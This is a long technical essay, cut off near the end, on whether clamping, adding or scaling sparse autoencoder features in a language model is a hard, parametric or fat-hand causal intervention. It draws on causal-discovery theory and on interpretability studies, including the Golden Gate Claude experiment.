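# Whether clamping sparse features is a clean causal intervention on a language model

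## Sparse features and the ways of editing them

Feature clamping is a technique for testing what a part of a language model's internal state does. A researcher picks one direction, called a feature, from a large learned dictionary, holds its strength at a chosen value while the model runs, and compares the resulting text with the model's normal output. The technique became widely known in May 2024 through Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) broke the model's internal state into millions of features, one of which was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped that feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to generate text identifying itself as the bridge.

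Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Another feature was active on errors in computer code. Clamping it high made the model produce an error message for a program that had no bug. Clamping it far below zero made the model predict what a buggy program would have printed without the bug. Anthropic also put the Golden Gate Bridge version of the model online for 24 hours. In the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the company called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

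When the text changes after such an edit, the researcher can safely conclude that the edit caused the change, since the two runs otherwise differ only in any sampling randomness. A stronger claim is that the feature plays the same role in the unedited model, so that when a user mentions the bridge in ordinary conversation, the feature helps produce the reply. An even stronger claim is that the feature is the model's representation of the bridge. How much the first claim supports the other two depends on what the edit does to the model's state.

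### From the residual stream to features

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which a stack of layers works on one vector of numbers per token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call that vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have output. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its result to it. If someone inserts a vector halfway up the stack, it therefore stays in the sum, and every later layer can read it unless some layer cancels it.

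The individual coordinates of such a state have no special standing for interpretation. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Neurons, the individual units inside a layer's feed-forward network (its MLP), are better candidates because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a single neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it learns to represent them as directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

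Neurons can still be a useful unit of analysis, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that around a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that circuits built from neurons could be as sparse as circuits built from learned features. Researchers therefore don't have to use learned features, which have drawbacks of their own.

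A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool that supplies those learned features. It is a small network that rewrites the model's state as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Write *h* for the residual stream vector at one token position. The encoder computes an activation for each feature *j*:

zⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · h + aⱼ)

Here wⱼ is a learned encoder vector, aⱼ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (Later SAEs often use other functions with a similar effect.) The decoder then multiplies each activation by a second learned vector and adds up the results. Whatever the sum fails to capture goes into a remainder, which gives the equation on which everything else rests:

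h = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + e

Here *b* is the decoder bias, a constant vector. The number zⱼ is the activation of feature *j*, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The vector dⱼ is that feature's decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues multiply the activation by the vector's original length, so that dⱼ has length one. The error term *e* is the part of the state that the SAE's reconstruction leaves out.

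The SAE is trained to keep both *e* and the number of active features small, but reducing one tends to increase the other. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, the three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's state, leaving up to 35% in the error term. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) includes both the features and this error term in its causal graphs, with the error term representing what the dictionary has not captured.

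The equation holds exactly for any SAE, even one with random directions dⱼ, because *e* is defined as whatever the SAE does not reconstruct. The decomposition alone is therefore not evidence that the model computes with these features.

### Four edits

To clamp feature *j*, Templeton and colleagues first split the state into the SAE's reconstruction and the error term. They then overwrite zⱼ with a fixed value *c*, decode again, and add back the error. Their methods section is explicit that they "leave the error term unchanged". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the same procedure out as formulas and still use it. Since the bias, the other features and the error all cancel, the whole operation comes down to one short step along dⱼ:

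h′ = h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

The other common edits have the same form, and differ in how long a step they take.

| Edit | What the researcher does | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | sets zⱼ to a constant *c* | h′ = h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ |
| Adding | adds a fixed multiple α of the decoder direction | h′ = h + αdⱼ |
| Scaling | multiplies zⱼ by a constant γ | h′ = h + (γ − 1)zⱼdⱼ |
| Ablation to zero | sets zⱼ to 0 | h′ = h − zⱼdⱼ |
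| Ablation to a mean | sets zⱼ to a reference average *r* | h′ = h + (r − zⱼ)dⱼ |

Suppose a feature has activation 2 on one token and 0 on the next. Clamping it to 10 adds 8dⱼ at the first token and 10dⱼ at the second. Adding with α = 10 contributes 10dⱼ at both and requires no encoder. Scaling by 5 adds 8dⱼ at the first token and nothing at the second. Zero ablation subtracts 2dⱼ at the first and leaves the second unchanged. The edits differ in whether and how the step depends on the existing activation. This determines which kind of intervention each one is in the vocabulary of causal discovery.

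Not every method keeps the error term. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, present their procedure as similar to the 2024 one, but their formula decodes the edited activations without adding *e* back. Taken as written, it removes *e* from the state as well as making the intended change. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which applies scaling to a vision model, keeps the original state and adds only the difference made by the edit, because reconstruction errors in every dimension would otherwise mix with the effect of the feature. Two experiments can therefore both be called feature steering and differ by the entire error term. How much that changes the results is an empirical question.

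### Where the edit goes and how strong it is

The formulas describe one token position, so a researcher must also choose which positions to edit. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every position of every input, so the Golden Gate edit affected how the model processed the user's question as well as its own reply. Jørgensen and Hansen do the same and include the special marker that opens the text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds its steering vector everywhere except the first position. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) steer only at the final position but ablate at every position after the first. The vision study edits only the image patches that carry at least 80% of the feature's total activation, to avoid changing regions where the feature is barely present.

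Researchers usually express the strength of an edit as a multiple of the feature's largest observed activation on some body of text. Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10 in these units. A negative value, which the encoder can never output, means a step in the opposite direction. They report that they typically had to go outside the observed range to get interesting behavior, and that extremes such as ±100 made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. They suspected that a concept normally comes with several related features active at once, so a single feature has to be pushed unnaturally hard to make up for the absence of the others. If they are right, ordinary text would rarely or never produce the edited state.

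Other groups choose the strength differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also uses multiples of the maximum, but adds them rather than clamping to them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps to one or two times a feature's mean activation on relevant cases, which is much closer to natural values. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 and chose the best one for each feature, using cross-validation to avoid scoring a strength on the same responses they had used to select it. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, calibrate the strength on five held-out prompts so that the text does not degenerate.

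These choices affect what a comparison between two edits can establish, since one edit may have a larger effect only because it is stronger. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took edits that made Llama 3.1 8B switch between "is" and "are", and rebuilt them from an alternative set of activations for the same features. The original edits had produced 175 switches on 304 inputs. Of those switches, 11 disappeared when the researchers rescaled the rebuilt edits to the same overall length as the originals, but all 175 survived when they rescaled them to cause an equally large shift in the model's output probabilities. The result therefore depended on how they defined equal strength.

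### Observing a feature and editing it

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For the code error feature, Templeton and colleagues checked that it was active on a misspelled variable in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, and that it was inactive on typos in English prose. These checks show when the feature is active, but not whether anything later in the model depends on it. The researchers acknowledged that in principle a feature could respond consistently to something "and then have no function". SAE training doesn't rule this out, because it rewards reconstruction and sparsity and doesn't measure effects on the model's output. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) therefore class SAEs as correlational and rely on interventions to establish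 that a feature plays a part in behavior.

Arad and colleagues give an example of a feature that responds to a word but doesn't make the model produce it. The feature, in an early layer of Google's Gemma 2, was strongly active on the word "primary", and its decoder direction also pointed toward that word. Moderate steering with it had no recognizable effect on the model's sentences. Strong steering produced the word "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, steering with a "hair" feature in a later layer produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Across the features they sampled, a close match to the input was typical of early layers, a strong effect on the output was typical of late layers, and few features had both. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap when AI agents searched for features. On their benchmark, the best agent score for picking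 features that single out a concept was 92.9, against 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features.

Guo and colleagues show that the gap is partly logical. Let *F* be the function that takes the state *h* to some output, such as the log-probability of an answer. Ordinary prompts reveal *F* only at the states they produce. Suppose an edit pushes *h* in a direction along which the natural states never vary. Changing *F*'s slope in that direction, by any amount up or down, leaves every observation the same. Unless something else rules out these altered versions of *F*, no correlation, average difference or regression on observed activations can determine the size of the edit's effect, or even its sign.

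A researcher who has the model's weights can avoid this problem by computing the gradient of *F*, which gives the response to a very small push in any direction. Across four pairings of a model with an SAE, predictions from the gradient had the correct sign for a single feature's ablation effect in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from regression. In an example that Guo and colleagues selected after the fact, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403.

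In a similar comparison in the 2024 experiments, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated the active features one at a time and recorded how the gap between the logits (the scores for possible next tokens) of "Sacramento" and "Albany" changed. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. By activation, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th and the California feature 97th. Over this prompt and one other, a feature's activation had a correlation of 0.12 with its ablation effect, compared with 0.81 for a gradient-based estimate. When they changed the sentence to one about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features no longer had much effect. They concede that the example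 is somewhat cherry-picked.

Ablations like these give more direct evidence about the unedited model than the bridge demonstration does. The Lakers feature was already active on that sentence, so removing it tests whether the model's answer depended on it. The bridge feature was inactive in the conversation until Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its natural maximum, so the model's strange reply is evidence about what that direction can do when it is added at that strength.

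## Hard, soft, parametric and fat-hand interventions

Clamping replaces a feature's activation, while adding and scaling modify the value the model computed. Experimenters in medicine and economics face a similar choice between setting a variable and nudging it. Causal discovery, the study of how to find out which variables cause which, has precise terms for these options and results about what experimenters can learn from each.

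### Causal graphs and hard interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly causes. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, use a medical example with three variables. A patient's age (A) affects which treatment the patient takes (T) and also affects the patient's health outcome (H), and the treatment affects the outcome too. If the graph includes every common cause of its variables, their joint probability splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

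P(A, T, H) = P(A) · P(T | A) · P(H | A, T)

The middle factor describes how age affects whether patients take the drug, and the last describes how age and the drug together affect health. An intervention on the treatment replaces the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged.

Eberhardt and Scheines represent an intervention as a switch, I, added to the graph. What they call a structural intervention on a variable X satisfies five conditions:

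1. The switch has two states, on and off.
2. When it is off, all the variables keep their ordinary distribution.
3. The switch is a direct cause of X and of nothing else.
4. Nothing causes the switch.
5. When it is on, X no longer depends on its parents. The factor P(X | parents of X) becomes P(X | I), and every other factor stays as it was.

The standard example is a drug trial in which a coin flip determines who gets the drug. The arrow from age (A) to treatment (T) disappears, and the joint probability becomes P(A) · P(T | I = on) · P(H | A, T). Other authors call this a hard, surgical or ideal intervention. Holding the target at one constant value is a special case of this kind of intervention.

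A made-up example shows why breaking the arrow helps. Suppose half the patients are old, 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones choose to take the drug, and the drug does nothing. Old patients recover 40% of the time and young ones 80%. An observer would see that 48% of those who took the drug recovered, against 72% of those who did not, and might conclude that the drug was harmful. If the experimenter instead assigns the drug by coin flip, both groups have the same mix of ages and both recover 60% of the time. This works even if the experimenter never measured age or thought of it.

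This protection against unmeasured common causes (confounders) is the main advantage of a hard intervention. Eberhardt and Scheines list two more. If the target and another variable are still associated after the coin sets the target, the target must be influencing the other variable, not the reverse. The experimenter also knows the target's exact distribution, which helps to estimate the effect's strength.

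### Parametric and other soft interventions

A parametric intervention satisfies the first four conditions and changes the fifth. When the switch is on, X still depends on all its parents, but its distribution changes from P(X | parents of X) to P(X | parents of X, I = on). Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of paying people an extra $10,000 a year to study how income affects health. Someone who would have earned $20,000 now has $30,000, and someone who would have earned $80,000 now has $90,000. Education and family background still influence income as they did before.

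The hard version of this experiment would assign incomes at random. It would be very expensive, and it would be unethical to withhold participants' normal pay and give some of them too little to live on. In other cases a hard intervention may be impossible, as the philosopher John Campbell has argued for mental states. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019), in *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, contrast alcohol consumption with blood pressure. An experimenter can often assign a person's alcohol intake regardless of what else influences it. The experimenter can't remove all the other causes of that person's blood pressure, but can still perturb a known cause.

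The arrows into the target remain, so the confounding does too. In the invented drug example, suppose an advertising campaign raises the share of patients taking the drug by ten percentage points in each age group, to 90% of the old and 30% of the young. The useless drug still looks harmful, because 50% of those who take it recover, against 75% of those who don't.

The experimenter can avoid the error by comparing the population with the campaign to the population without it. Overall recovery is 60% in both, which correctly suggests that the drug does nothing. This works because nothing about the patients influenced whether the campaign took place, and the campaign could affect recovery only through the drug. Economists use the same reasoning with instrumental variables. Comparing edited and unedited runs of a language model is like comparing the populations with and without the campaign,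 so its value depends heavily on whether the edit affects the output only through the feature.

Authors disagree about what to call these interventions. Eberhardt and Scheines put structural interventions at the hard end of a continuum and parametric ones at the soft end. Ghassami and colleagues use "soft" and "parametric" as synonyms. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause* (2013), calls every non-surgical intervention soft. Mascaro and Castelletti (2023), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions*, reserve "soft" for interventions that keep the target's parents the same, and use "general" for those that can also give it new parents. In one of their examples, a city limits traffic according to the air quality at the start of the week, which makes air quality a cause of traffic. They note that other authors also call such interventions soft.

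From here on, a *hard* intervention is one that determines its target's distribution by itself. A *soft* intervention changes how the target depends on its usual causes without cutting it off from them. A *parametric* intervention, the softest kind, keeps every arrow into the target and changes only the numbers that govern the dependence.

### What each kind can discover

A hard intervention on a variable hides what normally causes that variable. This is easy to overlook in a drug trial, where everyone already knows which variable is the possible cause. But suppose a researcher knows nothing about how A, B and C are related, and that in fact A causes B and both cause C. Setting C by coin flip breaks both arrows into it, so C is independent of A and B, exactly as it would be if neither had ever influenced it. The experiment therefore can't reveal those influences, and the researcher needs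 another one, such as setting A at random and checking whether C changes with it.

Eberhardt and Scheines count how many experiments a researcher needs in the worst case to find the whole graph for N variables. They assume that the researcher has measured every common cause, that no two causal paths cancel out exactly, and that the samples are large enough that chance doesn't matter.

| | One target per experiment | Several targets per experiment |
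|---|---|---|
| Hard interventions | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |
| Parametric interventions | N − 1 | 1 |

For 16 variables, hard and parametric interventions each require 15 experiments if a researcher can target only one variable at a time. If the researcher can target several at once, hard interventions require five experiments and parametric interventions require one.

The difference arises because hard interventions interfere with each other. If an experiment sets both A and B at random, it breaks any arrow between them, so it can't reveal which causes which. The researcher therefore has to run enough experiments that, for every pair of variables, at least one experiment targets one variable and leaves the other alone. Parametric interventions don't break arrows, so the researcher can apply them to N − 1 variables at once, each with its own independent switch.

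A statistical test then determines the direction of each arrow. Suppose the researcher knows that education and income are linked, and pays a supplement to people chosen at random. If income causes education, the supplement changes education, so the supplement and education are correlated. If education causes income, they are uncorrelated in the whole population but correlated among people with the same income. Of two people who both have $50,000, the one receiving a $10,000 supplement earned only $40,000 without it, and so probably has less education.

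Eberhardt and Scheines see no general sense in which either parametric or hard interventions are better for causal discovery. Parametric interventions require more conditional independence tests, each conditioning on more variables, so they need a larger sample for the same statistical power. They can also fail when there are unmeasured common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines give two different graphs over three variables, with hidden common causes, that no combination of parametric interventions on those variables can tell apart. With only two variables and one hidden common cause, parametric interventions on both variables are enough. Hidden common causes also affect hard interventions, because the number of experiments needed is no longer logarithmic in the number of variables.

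Eberhardt later constructed a case in which a soft intervention succeeds where every hard one fails. It has three observed variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones, u and v, each either on or off. In one version x affects z both directly and through y, and in the other only through y. The direct influence appears only when u and y are both on. When they are, turning x on lowers the probability of z from 0.8 to 0.65 if v is on, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 if v is off. Since v is on 40% of the time, the average is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8, the same as with no direct influence.

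No hard intervention on x, y and z, alone or together, distinguishes the two versions, but a small parametric change to y does. Normally, y is on with probability 0.8 when x and v are both on. Raising that probability to 0.85 makes y carry a little information about v. The two values of v then no longer average out exactly, and the direct influence of x becomes detectable in principle.

The example depends on a precise balance of probabilities, so it shows what is possible more than what is common. Eberhardt also points out that an experimenter can set a variable by coin flip without knowing its usual causes, but generally needs to know them to change one particular conditional probability from 0.8 to 0.85. An income supplement is an exception, because anyone can add a fixed sum to whatever a person already earns.

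### Fat-hand interventions and Woodward's conditions

All these results rely on the third condition, that the switch directly causes its target and nothing else. A *fat-hand* intervention directly changes other variables besides its target. The name suggests a hand too thick to turn one dial without moving the next. Eberhardt and Scheines treat such interventions as correlated interventions on two variables at once, and warn that these require a different discovery procedure and that the paper's theorems do not hold for them in general.

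Fat-handedness is separate from hardness. Assigning a drug by coin flip is a hard intervention, but it is also fat-handed if the patients who get the drug also get a daily visit from a nurse. An income supplement that comes with free health insurance is parametric and fat-handed. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, and that researchers don't yet have conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them.

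The philosopher James Woodward has given one of the most detailed accounts of what a proper intervention has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions on an intervention I that someone uses to learn whether X causes Y:

- **M1.** I is the only cause of X, so that X's usual causes no longer influence it.
- **M2.** I does not cause Y by a route that avoids X.
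- **M3.** Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that avoids X.
- **M4.** I leaves Y's other causes at the values they had, except for causes on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

Only hard interventions satisfy M1. An intervention that fails only M1 can still be useful, as the advertising example showed. Dong (2022) argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that soft interventions can give reliable information when researchers use them correctly.

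Failing M2 is more serious. The encyclopedia's example is a drug that has no effect of its own, given to patients who recover because of the placebo effect. The experimenter's action caused them to take the drug and to recover, but the drug did not cause the recovery.

M3 rules out a different mistake, which is letting the intervention depend on another cause of the effect. For example, falling atmospheric pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. If an experimenter moves the barometer's needle by hand but sets it to match the pressure, the needle's position will still correlate with storms even though it doesn't cause them.

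Woodward's conditions are relative to a particular outcome, Y. An intervention that also changes a third variable W is fat-handed, but it can still be used to study Y if W has no influence on Y. The same intervention could be useless for studying another outcome that W does affect. Dong uses "fat-handed" more narrowly, for an intervention that has a path to the outcome that avoids the target. In *Soft control*, Friend (2024) argues that some of the interventions researchers need for testing causal claims affect variables off the path, and that this is a problem for Woodward's theory.

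### Side effects through the target and around it

The exception in M4 matters because nearly every intervention changes more than one thing. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, the change in blood pressure doesn't invalidate a trial of whether the drug prevents strokes, because that is how the drug works. A *mediated* side effect like this one is a consequence of the change in the target. A *parallel* side effect, like the placebo response, is caused by the intervention but not by the change in the target.

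Simple algebra shows how differently the two affect the result. Suppose that Y = aX + cW, and that an experimenter raises X by an amount δ and wants to know how much Y changes per unit of X. If W depends on X, rising by b for each unit, then Y changes by (a + bc)δ. Dividing by δ gives a + bc, which is the correct total effect of X on Y. The experimenter may still want to know how much of it goes through W, but the total isn't wrong. (The encyclopedia notes that the two parts can even cancel, when a = −bc. X then has a direct effect on Y and no total effect.)

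Now suppose that W doesn't depend on X, but the intervention itself shifts W by η. Y changes by aδ + cη, and dividing by δ gives a + cη/δ, whereas the correct answer is a. The extra term depends on how much the intervention shifts W, so another way of raising X by the same amount could give a different result, possibly with the opposite sign.

In both cases the experimenter sees that X, W and Y changed, so a list of what changed is not enough to tell whether the result is sound. The experimenter also has to know how the intervention changed W. In principle, they can find out by applying the intervention while something else holds X fixed, which removes a mediated side effect but not a parallel one.

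Dong discusses a dispute about this kind of error. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman considered two trials that would reduce obesity by the same amount, one through exercise and the other through diet. They expected lower mortality in the exercise trial, since exercise has benefits that do not depend on weight, and concluded that it may be better to study diet and exercise than obesity itself. Dong replies that the difference in mortality could come entirely from these parallel effects, in which case obesity may still have a consistent effect of its own. Researchers could try to recover that effect by subtracting what exercise does for people whose weight stays the same, or by measuring a variable along the parallel route and adjusting for it, though the available data may not allow this.

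### Ambiguous manipulations

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the target variable itself. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe researchers who believe that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets to lower it. The researchers don't know that the total combines LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is a defined variable, meaning that its value is determined by definition from the values of HDL and LDL, so nobody can change it without changing one or both.

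In their example, each component is either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease depends on which one is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

An instruction to set total cholesterol to medium is therefore ambiguous. The risk of heart disease is 0.1 if a drug does this by raising HDL and lowering LDL, but 0.8 if it does the reverse. The risk in the untreated population works out to about 0.48 from the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume for HDL and LDL, so following the instruction could prevent much heart disease or cause it. People whose total is naturally medium have a risk of about 0.61, a mixture of the two cases, so observing them doesn't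 predict the effect of either drug.

Randomization doesn't solve the problem. A clinical trial of either drug would give one clear figure for the effect of medium cholesterol, but it wouldn't show that the figure depended on how the drug had changed total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines call such an answer misleading and would prefer to report the whole range of possible effects, or to say that the available information doesn't settle the question.

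Allowing for ambiguous manipulations reduces the number of causal questions that can be answered. Spirtes and Scheines consider what someone could infer from observations of total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. Of the twelve possible questions about whether changing one of these four variables would affect another, someone who assumes that every manipulation is unambiguous can answer six, while someone who allows for ambiguity can answer only two. But some of the additional answers are wrong. For example, someone who assumes no ambiguity would conclude that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the disease caused by HDL, although any diet that changes the total by changing HDL does affect it.

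A defined variable can still have a definite effect. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high. Every way of reaching a medium total then gives a risk of 0.3, so the researchers can ignore the components when they study heart disease. But the effect on the disease caused by HDL still depends on how the total changed. The effect of setting an SAE feature may likewise depend on how it is set, since many different states of the model give the feature the same activation.

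Dong distinguishes ambiguous manipulations from fat-hand ones because they call for different remedies. If an intervention on obesity has a parallel effect, a better intervention or a statistical correction may reveal the effect of obesity. But in the first version of the cholesterol example, total cholesterol has no single effect, however precise the intervention. Changing the total while holding HDL fixed would not isolate the total's effect, since that is just an intervention on LDL. Unless the ambiguity is small enough to tolerate, the researcher has to study the components instead of treating the total as a cause.

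## Which kind of intervention clamping, adding and scaling are

An edit to a language model easily meets most of Eberhardt and Scheines's conditions for an intervention. The researcher alone decides when to switch the edit on, so nothing in the prompt or the model causes the switch, and the model runs as usual when the edit is off. The remaining questions are whether the edit is hard or soft, and whether it is fat-handed.

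### Edits to a feature's activation

Suppose first that the target is the feature's activation, zⱼ, which the state h fully determines. An edit is then hard if the new activation no longer depends on h, and soft otherwise.

| Edit | New activation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping to *c* | *c* | hard |
| Adding α | zⱼ + α | parametric |
| Scaling by γ, other than 0 | γzⱼ | parametric |
| Scaling by 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | hard |
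| Ablation to a fixed mean *r* | *r* | hard |
| Clamping to *c* only where the feature is active | *c* if zⱼ > 0, otherwise 0 | soft |

Adding works like the $10,000 income supplement, since it raises the feature's activation by the same amount in every context. Clamping instead sets the activation to the same value everywhere, like giving everyone the same income. Clamping only where the feature is active falls in between, because the prompt still determines whether the feature is active but no longer how strongly.

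The table compares the edits in three contexts, with natural activations of 0, 1.25 and 6. Each cell gives the new activation, with the change in brackets.

| Natural activation | Clamp to 5 | Add 3 | Scale by 4 | Clamp to 5 if active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (+5) | 3 (+3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 1.25 | 5 (+3.75) | 4.25 (+3) | 5 (+3.75) | 5 (+3.75) |
| 6 | 5 (−1) | 9 (+3) | 24 (+18) | 5 (−1) |

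In the middle context, clamping and scaling both add 3.75dⱼ to the state, so the model's output is the same. An experiment on that context alone cannot distinguish a hard intervention from a parametric one, because they differ in what the rule does across contexts.

Clamping to 5 raises the activation in two of the contexts but lowers it in the third, where the feature was strongest, even if the researcher meant to turn the feature up. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose adding over clamping to avoid these sign flips. The flips can't happen when the clamp value is above every natural activation, as in the Golden Gate experiment, but they can when a researcher clamps to something like the feature's average.

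The average effect of clamping can be misleading when the clamp raises the activation in some contexts and lowers it in others. Suppose that each unit of dⱼ raises the logit of some word by 0.1 in the first two contexts and by 1 in the third. Clamping to 5 then changes the logit by +0.5, +0.375 and −1, an average fall of about 0.04, even though adding dⱼ raises the logit in every context and the clamp raises the activation by 2.58 on average. Adding 3 units of dⱼ instead changes the logit by +0.3, +0.3 and +3. The average is 1.2, which equals the step of 3 times the average sensitivity of 0.4.

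The discrepancy under clamping comes from a correlation between the size of the step and the model's sensitivity to it. Hard edits such as clamping and ablation set the activation to a fixed value, so the step depends on where the activation started. Guo and colleagues include a separate term for this correlation when they explain why predictions from observed activations differ from the effects of edits. The term can be large for ablation, but it is zero for adding, which changes the activation by the same amount on every prompt.

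A hard intervention protects against unmeasured common causes, but this matters less in a language model, because edited and unedited runs of the same prompt are identical up to the edit. A clamp still has the advantage that once the feature is at 5 in every context, differences in its activation can't explain any remaining differences between the contexts' outputs.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an algebraic property that also separates setting a variable from modifying it. When two hard interventions are applied in turn to the same variable, the second cancels the first. Clamping a feature to 5 and then to 8 leaves it at 8, but adding 3 and then 2 adds 5, and scaling by 4 and then by 2 scales by 8. Adding and scaling transform the rule that previously determined the activation, whereas clamping discards it. Geiger and colleagues call any rule that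 turns old mechanisms into new ones an *interventional*, and cite parametric interventions as an earlier example.

### What the later layers read

The unedited model runs without an SAE and never computes the feature's activation zⱼ, although the classification so far treats zⱼ as a variable in the model. The model's later layers take the state h as input. As Guo and colleagues point out, the encoder affects only the size of the edit, and the later layers compute the same function of the state as before. The activation is therefore a defined variable, like total cholesterol.

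Even clamping is at best a hard intervention on one measured quantity, zⱼ, and not on the whole vector h, which has thousands of dimensions. It replaces h with h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ, which keeps nearly everything the prompt contributed to h.

A two-dimensional example shows why this matters. The state is h = (2, 1), and two features have decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder vectors are w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25), with no offsets. The encoder gives both features an activation of 1.25, and 1.25d₁ + 1.25d₂ = (2, 1), so there is no reconstruction error.

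Clamping feature 1 to 5 adds 3.75d₁ and moves the state to (5.75, 1). Running the encoder again gives 5 for feature 1 and still gives 1.25 for feature 2, so the edit is clean by this measure.

Suppose that a unit in a later layer detects feature 2 by taking the dot product of the state with d₂. Its value is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 before the edit and 5.75 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 4.25 after it. The researcher would have produced the same increase of 2.25 by leaving feature 1 alone and raising feature 2 from 1.25 to 3.5. If the model uses this unit to detect the second concept, the clamp on feature 1 was a fat-hand intervention.

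The two measurements disagree because w₂ is at a right angle to d₁ and d₂ is not. SAE training doesn't require the encoder to match how the model's later weights use the state. Duan estimates that a small edit αd changes any later quantity φ by about α∇φ(h) · d, where ∇φ(h) is the direction in which φ increases fastest. Any later unit whose direction of increase overlaps with the decoder direction d will therefore change. Here the overlap is 0 for the encoder's reading of feature 2 and 0.6 for the later unit. Duan presents the formula as motivation for the experiments, and how widely such changes spread in real models has to be measured.

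### Why no linear encoder can isolate every feature

In the example, the encoder could at least keep its own two readings independent of each other, because two dimensions are enough for two features. A linear encoder can't do even this when the dictionary has far more features than the state has dimensions, as SAE dictionaries usually do.

The state has n dimensions and the dictionary has m features, with m greater than n. The encoder vectors wᵢ are the rows of an m × n matrix W, and the decoder directions dⱼ are the columns of an n × m matrix D. A step of one unit along dⱼ changes the encoder's reading of feature i by wᵢ · dⱼ, which is the entry in row i and column j of WD. If every such step changed the reading of its own feature by one unit and left the others unchanged, WD would be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either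 factor, and W and D each have rank at most n. Since n is less than m, WD can't be the identity.

So at least one edit must either change its own feature by the wrong amount or leak into another. The same kind of reasoning gives a minimum for the leakage. Suppose every edit changes its own feature by the right amount, so that the diagonal entries of WD are all 1 and add up to m. For a matrix of rank n or less, the squares of all the entries must then add up to at least m²/n. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives a root-mean-square leakage of at least

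√((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

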